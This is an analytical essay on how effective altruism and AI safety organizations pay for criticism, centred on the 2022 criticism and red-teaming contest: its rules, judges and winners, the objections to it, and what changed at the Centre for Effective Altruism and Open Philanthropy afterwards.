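# Criticism contests, red-teaming prizes and funded outside critics in effective altruism and AI safety

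## Why institutions pay their critics, and how to test the effect

Some institutions pay people to find fault with them. They offer prizes for the best critique, assign staff to attack the institution's plans, fund or hire a known skeptic, or commission outside reviews. Since 2022, organizations in effective altruism and AI safety have paid for all of these, mostly in public. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and network of organizations that try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. AI safety is the field that works on preventing harm from advanced AI systems, and much of its money and many of its people have come from EA.

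Asking for criticism makes an institution look more trustworthy, and it can keep looking that way even if nobody acts on the criticism. Whether the payments changed anything is therefore a separate question.

### The funders

Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012 to support the young movement. The centre also runs the EA Forum, a website where much of the movement's debate takes place. According to Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022), the movement spread from late-night conversations among Oxford graduate students to the strategy decks of Silicon Valley billionaires, and its emphasis shifted from saving people alive today toward helping people who might not be born for hundreds of thousands of years. Existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) became a central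 concern, and many in the movement came to see advanced AI as a leading source of it.

Four funders matter for what follows. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. It evaluates charities, mostly in global health, and recommends where donors should give. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grantmaker whose main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By June 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion to causes including global health, farm animal welfare and risks from AI. The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. EA Funds runs smaller pooled funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

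These bodies overlap considerably. GiveWell describes Coefficient Giving as one of its former projects, and says the two still share donors and sometimes evaluate grants together. Karnofsky co-founded both, and in 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic. The overlap was greater at EA Funds. According to its *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy supplied a substantial part of the budgets of the two funds just named and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, and the chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could therefore apply to one of the smaller funds and have the same person review the application.

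### Why criticism might run short

The people best able to judge a funder's estimate of AI risk have spent years on the subject, and because the field is so small, that funder has probably paid for some of those years. They may well be honest, but they need an income, and a convincing attack on the funder's premises could hurt their chances of another grant.

A would-be critic can lack money, since a careful refutation takes months and few employers want one. Critics can also lack access to the reasoning behind a grant, which is often in documents that only the grantmaker has. An outsider who manages without either may find that nobody with a budget reads the result. Insiders who have criticized the movement have said, some of them anonymously, that they feared for their future funding. The importance of this fear is hard to judge, because nobody can count the critiques that people were too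 frightened to write. Funders have said publicly that they welcome disagreement, but a grantee can confirm this only by disagreeing with them.

Lizka, finm and jtm (2022), who organized the 2022 effective altruism criticism contest, argued in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* that good criticism is probably "undersupplied" relative to its value, and that this would matter more as the movement grew. (The names are forum usernames; Lizka worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism.) If a critique is right, everyone who gives money more wisely afterwards benefits, but only the author gives up time and perhaps goodwill to write it. A prize partly compensates the author, but it doesn't give critics access or guarantee any readers beyond the judges.

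Payment can also bias what critics conclude, a problem readers raised within days. The commenter Ardenlk imagined a writer who starts out unsure whether effective altruists should care so much about how neglected a cause is, and concludes while writing that they should. A prize for critiques pushes that writer toward the opposite conclusion. Ryan Carey thought commissioned critiques were even worse for this, because the author has to stick with "X is bad" whatever the investigation finds. The organizer finm agreed that a contest should reward the process and leave the conclusion open, but added that a convincing negative finding about a key claim is usually more informative than a confirmation.

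Chris Leong's worry in the same thread is harder to answer. The more strongly you disagree with a piece, the more it looks like bad faith, because you notice small flaws that you would overlook in an essay you admire. So even a sincere panel that screens out bad faith will tend to screen out the critics whose views are furthest from its own. Another commenter, John Halstead, proposed skipping the open call and paying philosophers outside the movement, such as Michael Huemer, to critique its core essays. That would fix the shortage of distant critics, but the institution would be selecting its own critics, which has different weaknesses.

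### Four mechanisms

Red teaming has two meanings in this field. AI companies use the term for technical testing, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior from a model. In paid criticism, including contests and reviews, it means deliberately looking for ways an organization's reasoning or plans could be wrong. An internal red team, in this sense, is a group of staff whom an organization assigns to look for such errors in its own work.

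Institutions pay critics in three main ways, which differ mainly in who makes which decisions. A criticism contest is an open call with prizes. A commissioned review is an assessment by outsiders, named or anonymous, requested by the reviewed body or its funder. The third is a grant or job for someone who already disagrees.

| Mechanism | Who chooses the critic | Who sets the question | Who judges | Who must respond |
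|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism contest | Critics enter themselves | The organizer writes the criteria; entrants pick a target | A panel the organizer picks | Nobody, unless the rules say so |
| Internal red team | Management | Management | Management | The team under attack, if management insists |
| Grant or post for a skeptic | The funder or employer | Mostly the skeptic | Readers, and the funder at renewal | Nobody, as a rule |
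| Commissioned review | The reviewed body or its funder | The same body, in its brief | Reviewers judge the work; the body judges the review | The reviewed body, if it promised a reply |

These are the usual arrangements, but some cases differ. For instance, a contest could have outsiders judge the entries, or an organization under review could commit in advance to publishing the review, whatever it concludes.

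Internal red teams have the best access and the least independence. Contests reach people the institution has never heard of, but those people work from public documents and to a deadline someone else sets. A commenter on *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022* (2022) thought the deadline did damage, because criticism written to the judges' timetable would be more likely to share the movement's basic assumptions and quibble over details. The commenter thought excellent criticism already existed and deserved rewarding. Funded skeptics have the most freedom to choose their questions, but often nobody is obliged to answer them. Reviewers have a defined subject, but whoever writes their brief decides what it covers.

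### A ladder of effects

"The criticism had an impact" can mean almost anything, from a polite reply to a resignation. Five rungs make the cases comparable:

1. Somebody with authority over the matter read the criticism.
2. It changed a belief that person or institution had stated.
3. It changed an analysis, such as a cost-effectiveness model or a probability estimate.
4. It changed a grant or a plan.
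5. It changed a rule, or who holds power.

Getting noticed is the first step, and it is easier than critics sometimes suppose. When the writer Zvi Mowshowitz posted an unpaid objection on Twitter to the announcement of the 2022 contest, Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, joined the discussion within days. Mowshowitz praised his willingness to engage.

A change can skip rungs, as when an organization drops a plan because the criticism embarrassed it, though its private beliefs stay the same. An organization may also revise a model and find that the new estimate still justifies funding. A higher rung doesn't necessarily mean a more valuable change. Cancelling one small grant is on rung four, but a large correction to an estimate that guides hundreds of grants starts on rung three and may be worth far more. Rungs four and five still matter most for judging whether paid criticism does anything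 besides reassure, because a revised belief that never affects a decision is easy to announce. "Changed decision" ought to mean a decision that would have been different without the criticism.

### Would it have happened anyway?

*Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (ClaireZabel, 2022) excerpts an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Alexander discussed a detailed critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice program. (ClaireZabel worked at Open Philanthropy, but not on that program.) The obvious conclusion was to cancel the program, but it had already been canceled. As Alexander noted, this left a smaller lesson, something like reforming the process so that the next cancellation comes sooner.

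Somebody who saw only the critique and the end of the program might have scored it as rung four. Asking how likely the change was without the criticism guards against this mistake. Suppose a grantmaker had a 70% chance of ending a grant this year without a critique, and a 90% chance once one appeared. If the grant ends, the grantmaker can truthfully report that it read the critique and ended the grant, but the critique raised the chance by only 20 percentage points. A critique can also affect only the timing of a decision. If it brings an inevitable decision forward by a year, it saves a year's money, which may be a lot, but doesn't change what the institution eventually does.

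Even when paid criticism makes a difference, there is a second counterfactual, which is whether it would have been written without the payment. Fin argued for the contest partly because some people already have considered critiques in their heads and only need to write them out. Lizka and colleagues also promised to accept pieces that people posted before the rules existed. Both choices are sensible, and both make it more likely that some prize money rewards work people would have done unpaid. The prizes might still encourage future critics, but that is a separate effect and needs its own evidence.

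Most of the evidence on either question is self-reported by the institutions, which makes it weak. People who say a critique changed their mind often paid for it and want the money to have been well spent. People are also bad at remembering what they were about to do before they read something. The bias can run the other way too, since an organization that has quietly fixed an embarrassing error may prefer to say it was planning the change all along. Dated documents from before and after the criticism are better evidence, especially if the institution wrote down in advance what would change its mind. GiveWell's count of grants that criticism changed is still a self-report, but it is specific enough for someone to dispute.

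### The reassurance charge

The best-known objection to paid criticism concerns foundational criticism, meaning criticism of an institution's basic premises or power structure rather than of errors within its accepted methods. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2022) first praised the contest for soliciting criticism and paying substantial prizes for it. He then argued that the announcement invited attacks on effective altruism's tactics, and to some extent its strategy, while treating the underlying framework as given. He thought such a contest was still worth having if nobody mistook it for the deeper kind of criticism. But he feared that people would, and that everyone involved could then say the movement had sought criticism, received it and dealt with it, which would remove the pressure for a real challenge. He didn't accuse the organizers of planning this. He thought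 systems that produce such announcements drift that way unless somebody resists.

Alexander had argued nearly the reverse a little earlier. He couldn't have predicted the verdict of the specific critique of the criminal justice program before reading it, and he could name people who would lose status from it and push back. Sweeping criticism, such as the complaint that effective altruists think too individualistically, was predictable, threatened nobody he could name and gave readers little to act on. He compared this to physics, where a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit helped overturn Newtonian gravity and vague dissatisfaction with the theory did not. He thought a hundred dull complaints about particular bad decisions might reveal a broader failure, while paying people to preach would just produce more preaching. He allowed that sweeping criticism is sometimes useful. In a follow-up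 carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he said he had expected somebody to write the opposite article, arguing that organizations accept specific criticism to fend off the paradigmatic kind.

Alexander seems right about criticism that is merely large and vague, but his own test counts against him when the foundational criticism is about power. "One foundation controls too much of this field's money" is as sweeping as anything he complains of, yet anyone can name the people who would lose from it. It also implies an action at the top of the ladder. The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, at least for criticism of this kind. Whether institutions that pay for small corrections become less willing to consider large ones remains an empirical question.

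Critics of these programs tend to overlook that an unchanged decision may mean the criticism was wrong. Sophia, a commenter on the contest's pre-announcement, argued in statistical terms that a contest can err by accepting a false critique or by rejecting a true one, and that it should tolerate more of the first error to get less of the second. A contest run this way will attract, and sometimes reward, a fair number of critiques that a well-run institution should not act on.

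By the same reasoning, some reassurance is earned. Take a donor who thinks it 70% likely that a funder's strategy is basically sound. The funder holds a contest that would expose a fatal flaw, if there were one, four times in five, and no fatal flaw turns up. Assuming a sound strategy never produces a convincing fatal critique, the donor should now be about 92% confident:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

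If the contest would have caught the flaw only one time in ten, the same result justifies only a slight rise, to about 72%. Mowshowitz was worried about the kind of donor who would go to 92% after this second contest. These numbers are invented. A funder can't easily measure its contest's real detection rate, and has to guess it from who could enter, what they could see and who judged the entries.

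## The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest: rules, winners and objections

The three organizers who had suggested the contest in March 2022 opened it that June, this time under their full names. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) set aside $100,000 for prizes and promised to award all of it. The money came from the Future Fund's regranting program, which gave other people budgets for making grants. Lizka Vaintrob's employer, the Centre for Effective Altruism, handled the logistics. Fin Moorhouse was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Joshua Teperowski Monrad worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving.

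### The rules and the judges

Vaintrob and colleagues published the rules on June 1, and entrants had until September 1. Winners would get $20,000, runners-up $5,000 and honorable mentions $1,000. The organizers said they might award a further $100,000 for a piece that looked likely to change the movement's course very significantly. Anyone could enter, anonymously if they liked, with work written since the pre-announcement on March 25. People could also refer a critique whose author hadn't entered, and collect 5% of any prize it won.

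The judges would mainly consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important, which included making them much more or less confident. They would also look for seven qualities, though an entry didn't need all of them. It should be critical, though it could end up agreeing with its target, and it should deal with something that mattered to the movement's ability to do the most good. Where possible, it should recommend a specific, realistic action or change of belief. Entrants should be open about their expertise and confidence, know the existing replies, say something new, and stick to a few arguments about a few targets.

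The organizers had no preference for caution over haste, and said they would be as interested to hear that the movement wasn't weird enough as that it was too weird. They discouraged diatribes and "punching down". They also warned against criticizing a particular person's actions, especially without asking that person first, and against speculating about anyone's motives or character. These rules protect people from smears, but they also make it harder to ask where the money comes from, because in a movement that depends on very few donors that question is usually about a particular person.

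Ten people agreed to judge. Three worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism or sat on its board, and a fourth was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. No judge could veto a winner, which made it harder for one offended judge to block an entry. At least two judges would read every submission, with help from outside experts on technical ones. Judges would step aside if they or the organizers thought a conflict of interest would keep them from judging fairly, and entrants could request that a particular judge step aside. The organizers set no similar rule for entries that criticized the donor.

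### What came in and what won

The contest drew 341 submissions, more than the organizers had expected. The panel disqualified about 45, usually because the author had written the piece too early, and treated about 60 as finalists. It divided $120,000 among 31 entries. It didn't award the extra $100,000, presumably because the judges didn't think any entry was likely to redirect the movement.

The judges cast nearly 800 votes between them. Two votes for every submission already accounts for 682, which left little more than a hundred for telling the finalists apart. Every top and second prizewinner had at least four votes, but some honorable mentions had only two, so at the lower end a prize could depend on which two people happened to read the piece. Gavin Leech and Bruce Tsai alone cast over a quarter of the votes. (Tsai and Aaron Gertler joined the panel after one judge withdrew.)

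One judge read 170 entries, half of those submitted, and described them in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. Most entrants made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. The organizers had hoped to hear from outside experts and did, but the outsiders often didn't know what the movement currently believed. Academics tended to criticize a version of effective altruism that was years out of date, and a few addressed only what the philosopher Peter Singer had written in 2009. The judge thought the fairest complaint from outsiders was that the choice between causes depends on delicate philosophical questions, and that effective altruists mostly don't act as if they know this.

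Here are the top and second prizes, grouped roughly as the judges grouped them.

| Type | Entry | Prize | What the judges liked | What they disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an analysis | Alex Bates, two posts on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and uncertainty | $25,000 | He rebuilt the model and proposed concrete improvements | GiveWell's recommendations might not need to change |
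| Review of an analysis | Jennifer Lin, on an influential forecast of when advanced AI will arrive | $20,000 | Clear, and aimed at central assumptions | Little help for people who have to decide anyway |
| Philosophy | Lukas Gloor, on population ethics | $20,000 | Ambitious, with room for common intuitions | Very abstract, sometimes speculative |
| Concept or assumption | Haydn Belfield, on mistaken beliefs about being in an arms race | $5,000 | A concrete danger with a historical parallel | Vague suggestions |
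| Concept or assumption | Toby Crisford, against "anthropic shadow" | $5,000 | Patient, step-by-step reasoning | A niche idea with little effect on priorities |
| Organization | Anonymous, on Animal Charity Evaluators | $5,000 | Detailed, and focused on big problems | Perhaps not new; minor errors |
| Organization | Anonymous, on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community building | $5,000 | Thorough and fair | Generic advice, partly about old problems |
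| Organization | Nuño Sempere, on Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants | $5,000 | Tested $200 million of grants by a very important funder | Ignored indirect effects; speculated about the funder's reasons |
| The movement as a whole | Tyler Alterman, on his path into and out of an all-consuming altruism | $5,000 | A rich account of disillusionment | Vague advice and an unconvincing alternative |
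| The movement as a whole | Michael Nielsen, notes on effective altruism | $5,000 | Knowledgeable, with some new problems | No alternative; some weakly justified conclusions |

Population ethics deals with choices that affect who will exist, and philosophers usually approach it by ranking whole outcomes as better or worse. Gloor started instead from a person deciding how to act. He argued that everyone must follow a minimal morality, roughly "don't be a jerk", and beyond that may choose which good to pursue. If he is right, someone can care a great deal about doing more good without having an overwhelming obligation to maximize it. Crisford argued that anthropic shadow is a confusion. Anthropic shadow is the idea that humanity's record understates the risk of extinction, since nobody would be around to observe a record that ended in extinction.

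The rest were twenty honorable mentions: seven philosophical pieces, two on climate and energy, four on specific organizations and seven on how the movement works in practice. Three winners across the whole list used throwaway names, and all three criticized organizations or their hiring. This would be expected if people fear for their careers, but three cases can't establish much.

One honorable mention went to an unpublished critique that Sempere had sent to the organization it concerned. The judges encouraged him to report within 12 months on how the organization had addressed it, or to publish it if the organization had ignored its core claims. This sensible request was the closest the results came to requiring organizations to respond to criticism, but it was addressed to the critic rather than the organization.

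In eight of the table's ten rows, the judges' reservations included doubt about what anyone should do differently. The exceptions were the pieces on Animal Charity Evaluators and on criminal justice grants. When the organizers announced the winners, they wrote that criticism is only useful if it leads to actual changes, though a contest can also reward good thinking that doesn't change decisions.

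### Foundations and recommendations

One panelist suspected that the more a piece criticized the movement's foundational assumptions, the fewer clear or actionable recommendations it offered. The panelist reasoned that laying new foundations and working out clear actions both take a lot of effort, so few authors manage both in one piece. Gloor's entry fits this pattern, as does an honorable mention by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who brought risk aversion into the argument about extinction. The judges valued his summary of the case against expected utility theory (the standard rule of weighing each outcome's value by its probability) but found the conclusions hard to act on.

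If the panelist was thinking mainly of the winners, though, the way judges choose could produce the same pattern. Suppose depth of criticism and quality of recommendations were unrelated across all 341 submissions, and judges gave credit for each. An entry weak in one would need to be strong in the other to win, so the two would appear to trade off among the winners. Telling these explanations apart would require the full set of submissions, and the organizers decided against publishing even the list of finalists because they hadn't vetted those pieces enough to promote them.

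*What I learned from the criticism contest* gives another reason why the winners might not look fundamental. It suggests that a really deep challenge doesn't move you when you read it, but makes you notice a problem slightly sooner the next time it comes up. After about three years, you have become a different person and forgotten the essay. Its example is a 2012 argument between 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organization, and some Marxists, after which the two sides ended up closer than one would expect.

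This theory is psychologically plausible, but it poses a problem for the contest. The organizers planned to announce winners within a month of the deadline, so if it is right, a panel that judged entries by whether they had changed its members' minds would have missed the ones that mattered most. The theory is also convenient for judges, because for three years, and perhaps forever, they can't tell a critique that had no effect from one that is slowly working.

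### Mowshowitz's reading of the rules

Zvi Mowshowitz entered an essay objecting that the contest took the movement's framework as given. He listed 21 assumptions that he saw as part of that framework. The first was utilitarianism, with alternatives treated at best as mistakes. Others included an emphasis on what people can see and measure, the distribution of money through grants and applications, and the belief that it is good to convert others to the movement. He agreed with a few of the assumptions, including the importance of existential risk, and disagreed strongly with 13.

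Most of the essay closely examines the judging criteria. He argued that if the aim was to change minds, the judges should ask only whether their own minds had changed. The seven virtues might help an author do that, but scoring them separately would penalize a piece that changed minds in the wrong format. He compared this to a teacher taking off marks for the margins of an essay on population ethics.

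Mowshowitz's best point was about the request for constructive criticism. A red team's job is to find where a plan will fail, not to repair it, and people who have found a serious problem but no solution will often keep quiet if they expect to lose marks for it. The organizers had written that it was fine just to point out where something was going wrong, but Mowshowitz read "fine" as a polite way of saying that it wasn't. He admitted that the literal wording often didn't support him and that he was describing an impression the phrases made. A reader who treats reassurance as a veiled warning is hard to satisfy, but he did suggest replacement wordings and said he would reconsider if other people turned out to read the phrases differently.

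He also distrusted a large panel of insiders, which he expected to reach consensus by averaging its members' views. He could see the case for insiders, since finding out whether effective altruists have changed their minds requires asking them. But that defense works only if judges score changed minds, and it gets weaker the more they score the virtues. One panelist, who described holding left-leaning views and rejecting consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results alone, later liked Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of people strongly opposed to the movement. Having both panels judge the same entries would have cost little and shown how much the choice of judges mattered.

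Mowshowitz had called the choice of winners an informative experiment. If he meant that only criticism accepting the movement's assumptions could win, he was wrong. Alterman's winning entry attacked the habit of treating everything in life as a means to impact, and Gloor's rejected the usual way of thinking about the value of outcomes. The panel gave Mowshowitz an honorable mention and singled out his list of the movement's assumptions. The judge who read 170 entries put his essay among the best posts they disagreed with and found only two errors in the list. That judge therefore agreed that the movement holds nearly all of these assumptions, but disputed the conclusions Mowshowitz drew from them.

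A weaker claim, that the criteria tilted the results, is better supported. The judges marked his essay down for lacking recommendations that many people in the movement would find actionable, the criterion he had complained about. But the essay ended with several recommendations. The organizers could have adopted at least one of them, judging entries only by whether they changed minds, before picking any winners.

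### Alexander's psychiatrists

In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, Scott Alexander noted that criticism was already popular on the EA Forum. A careful post by a community leader might get 25 to 50 upvotes, while a post arguing against basing development aid on randomized trials got 389 and was the sixth most upvoted ever.

His main example of why specific criticism stings more than sweeping criticism came from his own profession, psychiatry. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting, he found many sessions accusing the field of racism and bias. He wrote that a psychiatrist there would agree enthusiastically that the field is systemically racist and that the real problem is capitalism. The same psychiatrist might argue if asked why they prescribe esketamine for stubborn depression instead of ordinary ketamine, particularly if the questioner hinted that they were letting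 regulators and drug companies decide for them. (Ketamine is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and esketamine is one of them, sold separately.) The esketamine question implies that this doctor may be failing patients whom another doctor would help and needs to read more, while the complaint about racism doesn't accuse anyone present of a particular mistake.

The contest judges' comments give Alexander some support. The judges praised Nielsen's broad critique, which won $5,000, and several of them adopted one of its phrases. At least one judge thought that part of Sempere's specific critique, which won the same amount, insinuated more than the evidence warranted.

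In a reply that Alexander quoted on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Mowshowitz said that the psychiatrists were performing and that another profession's conference would have the same talks. He then described a third kind of criticism, missing from Alexander's contrast between familiar sweeping complaints, which get applause, and specific ones, which get an argument. If someone really questioned psychiatry as a whole, rightly or wrongly, he said, people at the conference would look at them funny and find a way to ignore them. That seems right, and it means that we can't judge how an institution treats serious challenges to its premises from its applause for ritual complaints. Such challenges are also hard to study, because bad ideas get ignored too.

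### EA judo

The panelists picked up the phrase "EA judo", which Nielsen (2022) used for a way of absorbing criticism. Suppose somebody says that paying for malaria nets is a mistake, because poor countries need economic growth and nets won't bring it. An effective altruist can answer that the movement wants to do the most good, so if the critic has evidence that growth does more good than nets, the movement should fund growth. The critic meant to attack effective altruism but is now helping to decide what it should fund. Better objections make the movement look stronger, because it appears able to accommodate them.

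Nielsen thought at least half of the outside criticism he had heard was of this kind. He considered the judo move legitimate and one of the movement's most attractive features, and compared it to science, which also improves by absorbing objections. But he worried that it doesn't work on every objection. Many people accept the goal of doing the most good but doubt that these institutions can achieve it, because of fashion, power games or careerism. The judo response is to ask for evidence of these problems and promise to fix them. Nielsen compared this to the way communists and libertarians say of each failure that it wasn't a true test of their system. He argued that a principle is good partly because people can carry it out in practice, so if the practical failures persist, something is wrong with the principle too.

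The organizers defined an important issue as one that matters for "our ability to do the most good as a movement", so any winning objection was by definition a contribution to the movement. A critic who thought the movement should shrink or disappear had nothing to gain by entering. The panelist with left-leaning views noticed that the most vocal online critics had stayed away, and asked why they would want to improve something they thought shouldn't exist.

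Nielsen's $5,000 prize is unlikely to have prompted his notes, though it may have brought them readers. He released them on June 2, the day after the contest opened, and wrote that they were not aimed at effective altruists. They are long, so he must have written most of them before the rules existed.

### How many winners criticized effective altruism?

A forum user later went through the 31 winning entries in a comment on *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*, a post introducing Bob Jacobs's essay about the influence of a few wealthy donors on the movement. The commenter thought only four of the entries were criticism of effective altruism: Alterman's, Nielsen's, Abraham Rowe's list of critiques he wanted to read, and a piece by a writer named Helen on becoming disillusioned with the movement. To count, a criticism had to be one that a skeptical outsider would make, or one that might lead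 a member to think less of the movement or consider leaving. Mowshowitz's essay didn't count because it criticized the contest. The commenter did not judge the quality of the other 27.

Applying this test means guessing how readers would react. A rule based on each entry's target is easier to check against the judges' published summaries. Under this rule, an entry counts if the judges described its target as a basic premise of the movement, or the movement's culture or power structure as a whole. Entries that target a single organization, estimate, practice or supporting argument don't count.

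Twelve entries pass. They include the commenter's four and Mowshowitz's essay, which the judges described as a way of getting at the community's unspoken assumptions. Étienne Fortier-Dubois passes for arguing that the movement has a blind spot about aesthetics. The other six are philosophical:

- Gloor on population ethics
- Pettigrew on expected utility
- Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer on estimating value per additional unit of resources
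- David Thorstad on the assumptions behind the case for reducing existential risk
- Magnus Vinding on whether it is good to create happy people
- Spencer Greenberg on whether effective altruism fits with the belief that there are no objective moral truths

Three more are borderline. Jan Kulveit listed ways that money can make things worse, Michael Plant questioned the philosophical assumptions behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand wrote about vegan nutrition, which the judges thought reflected badly on the community's reasoning in general.

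| Rule | Entries out of 31 | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' own heading for broad criticism of the movement | 2 | $10,000 |
| The commenter's test | 4 | $12,000 |
| Target is a premise, or the culture or power structure as a whole | 12 | $39,000 |
| The same, with the three borderline cases | 15 | $42,000 |
| Target is any idea, institution, project or community in the movement | about 30 | about $119,000 |

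The first row is low partly because the judges used that heading only for the larger prizes. Gloor's piece accounts for $20,000 of the $39,000 in the third row, so excluding it as more a new theory than a criticism would leave 11 entries and $19,000. The last row uses the organizers' definition of what counted as effective altruism and leaves out only Plant's second winning entry, a proposal about moral uncertainty whose summary contains no criticism.

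The commenter's count of four is therefore defensible, but it is near the bottom of the range. Most of the entries that separate four from twelve are philosophical, and Nielsen's puzzle applies to them too, since an argument against expected utility theory could be seen as an attack on effective altruism or a contribution to it. These counts also can't show that the judges were biased, because that depends on how many submissions were of the same kind. Four of the 31 winners is about 13%, which would mean the judges favored such entries if they made up only 5% of submissions, but passed them over if they made up 40%.

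Judging by the summaries, under every rule except the loosest, none of the twelve is mainly about who controls the movement's money or makes its decisions. Kulveit's borderline piece comes closest. One of the submissions on this subject examined the movement's demographics and power structures, using the example of how GiveWell decides what different benefits are worth, and recommended making such decisions more democratically. The left-leaning panelist thought it should have won at least $5,000.

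Another entry argued that effective altruism had failed to face its own conflicts of interest. Its main example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The author wrote that the movement relied so heavily on his money that it had an incentive to adopt political and moral positions that suited him, and that 80,000 Hours had covered him very favorably while he was a major donor. A second panelist hesitated before including the entry in a list of notable ones that missed out.

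Both essays may have lost on their merits, and the second panelist didn't accept all the claims about Bankman-Fried. But Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, was paying for the prizes through its fund, and the conflict-of-interest rules covered only the judges. FTX collapsed weeks after the panel announced its winners.

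## What changed after the 2022 contest

In *Winners of the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*, the organizers asked to hear about any entry that had changed somebody's mind or actions. Nobody had to reply, so readers must piece together an entry's effects from comment threads, revised web pages and announcement dates. Apart from GiveWell's reply to the deworming critique, which included figures, the fullest response came from the organization that had handled the contest's logistics.

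### The Centre for Effective Altruism and its anonymous critic

In *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, an anonymous critic used public information to review every project the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had run to build the movement. The main complaint was that CEA rarely evaluated its projects in public, and so repeated its mistakes. For example, EA Ventures, a grant program, closed in 2016 after giving out very little, and CEA never published an account of what had gone wrong. Its successors, EA Grants and Community Building Grants, also had too few staff and missed their own deadlines, and grants in 2018 and 2019 came to about $2 million instead of the intended $6 million. The critic thought CEA had improved a good deal under the managers who took over in 2019.

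CEA staff checked the facts before publication, and Max Dalton, who ran the organization, answered the suggestions one by one.

| Suggestion | CEA's answer |
|---|---|
| Make its public "Mistakes" page accurate, or delete it | Added many of the mistakes and deliberately left out others |
| Explain how it decides which causes to feature | Published a page on how it selects content |
| Separate the operations team from CEA | Already under way |
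| Hire staff to evaluate programs | Already on a list of possible hires, behind other roles |
| Publish more evaluations | Unsure that the benefits outweigh the costs |
| Publish the internal evaluation of EA Grants | No, because it isn't worth the staff time |
| Keep a public list of its commitments | Not a priority, as CEA tries to avoid public commitments |
| Discuss its governance in public | A matter mainly for the board |

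The first row is a real effect. CEA told the critic that the review had uncovered problems it hadn't known about, so it could not already have been planning to disclose them. The new Mistakes page is a changed public statement, which is rung two of the ladder. The page on selecting content is harder to place, because a published policy looks like a new rule but CEA may only have written down what it was already doing. In 2019 Dalton had conceded that CEA had "a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways". (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.) By his account, the critic's comments influenced at least the timing of a draft post on the subject. Dalton also agreed that CEA had been wrong to advertise its own jobs from a Twitter account that seemed to belong to the whole movement, and said it was stopping, which is a very small change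 in practice.

CEA mostly accepted suggestions that required few resources, and refused or postponed those that would take much staff time or give outsiders more influence. Commenters disagreed about what this showed. One was sure that CEA's staff would agree that public evaluations were really valuable. The critic replied that CEA had repeatedly postponed these evaluations, even after promising them. Another commenter added that doing something only if it requires almost no resources is almost the opposite of finding it really valuable.

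Dalton argued that CEA already answered to its board and its funders, who sent critical feedback about once a week, and that a few well-informed people would discuss governance more productively than a crowd. This is a reasonable response to the charge that nobody supervises CEA, but it doesn't answer the critic's other point, that the board favored longtermist causes more than the movement's members did and so was badly placed to notice when CEA favored them too much.

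The prize probably had little to do with these changes, because CEA had discussed drafts with the critic before the judges could choose a winner. At most, the contest deserves credit for prompting someone to write the review. Joshua Monrad, one of the organizers, had warned when the contest opened that critiques can be "worse than nothing" if they make people look receptive but lead to no change. The critic used the same phrase to describe CEA's old Mistakes page.

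### A critique that arrived seven months late

In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (June 16, 2022), Sempere estimated that Open Philanthropy's roughly $200 million in criminal justice grants had done distinctly less good than its global health grants. He was fairly sure that the funder could have realized this earlier and acted on it.

As Scott Alexander noted, Open Philanthropy had already left the field. According to *With More Donors on Board* (2021), Open Philanthropy closed the program in November 2021 and turned it into an independent organization, Just Impact. It gave Just Impact $50 million to start with, and five other donors committed $39 million.

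Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* called the change a natural progression for the program and a useful experiment in spinning off mature programs. It still described criminal justice reform as an important and underfunded cause. Funders seldom disparage a program while asking other donors to take it over, so the announcement may not have given the full explanation.

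Sempere's criticism of how the funder makes decisions could still have had an effect. He later explained that he had speculated about the funder's reasons partly because, if he had given only his estimates, readers would immediately have assumed that Open Philanthropy knew something he didn't. Another forum writer objected that the program was meant to build a political movement, so counting the healthy years of life gained so far was the wrong way to judge it. Open Philanthropy staff read Sempere's post before he published it, which puts it on rung one. There is no clear public evidence that it went higher.

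### Critiques with no clear recipient

It is unclear whether Animal Charity Evaluators replied to its anonymous critic or changed anything. The critic wanted it to describe its recommended charities more clearly, compare charities across different kinds of work, give more credit to campaigns for welfare reforms, and do more original research instead of acting as a fund. Somebody could check much of this by comparing its current website and later reviews with those from 2022. Until someone does, the entry can't be placed on the ladder, though it may still have had an effect.

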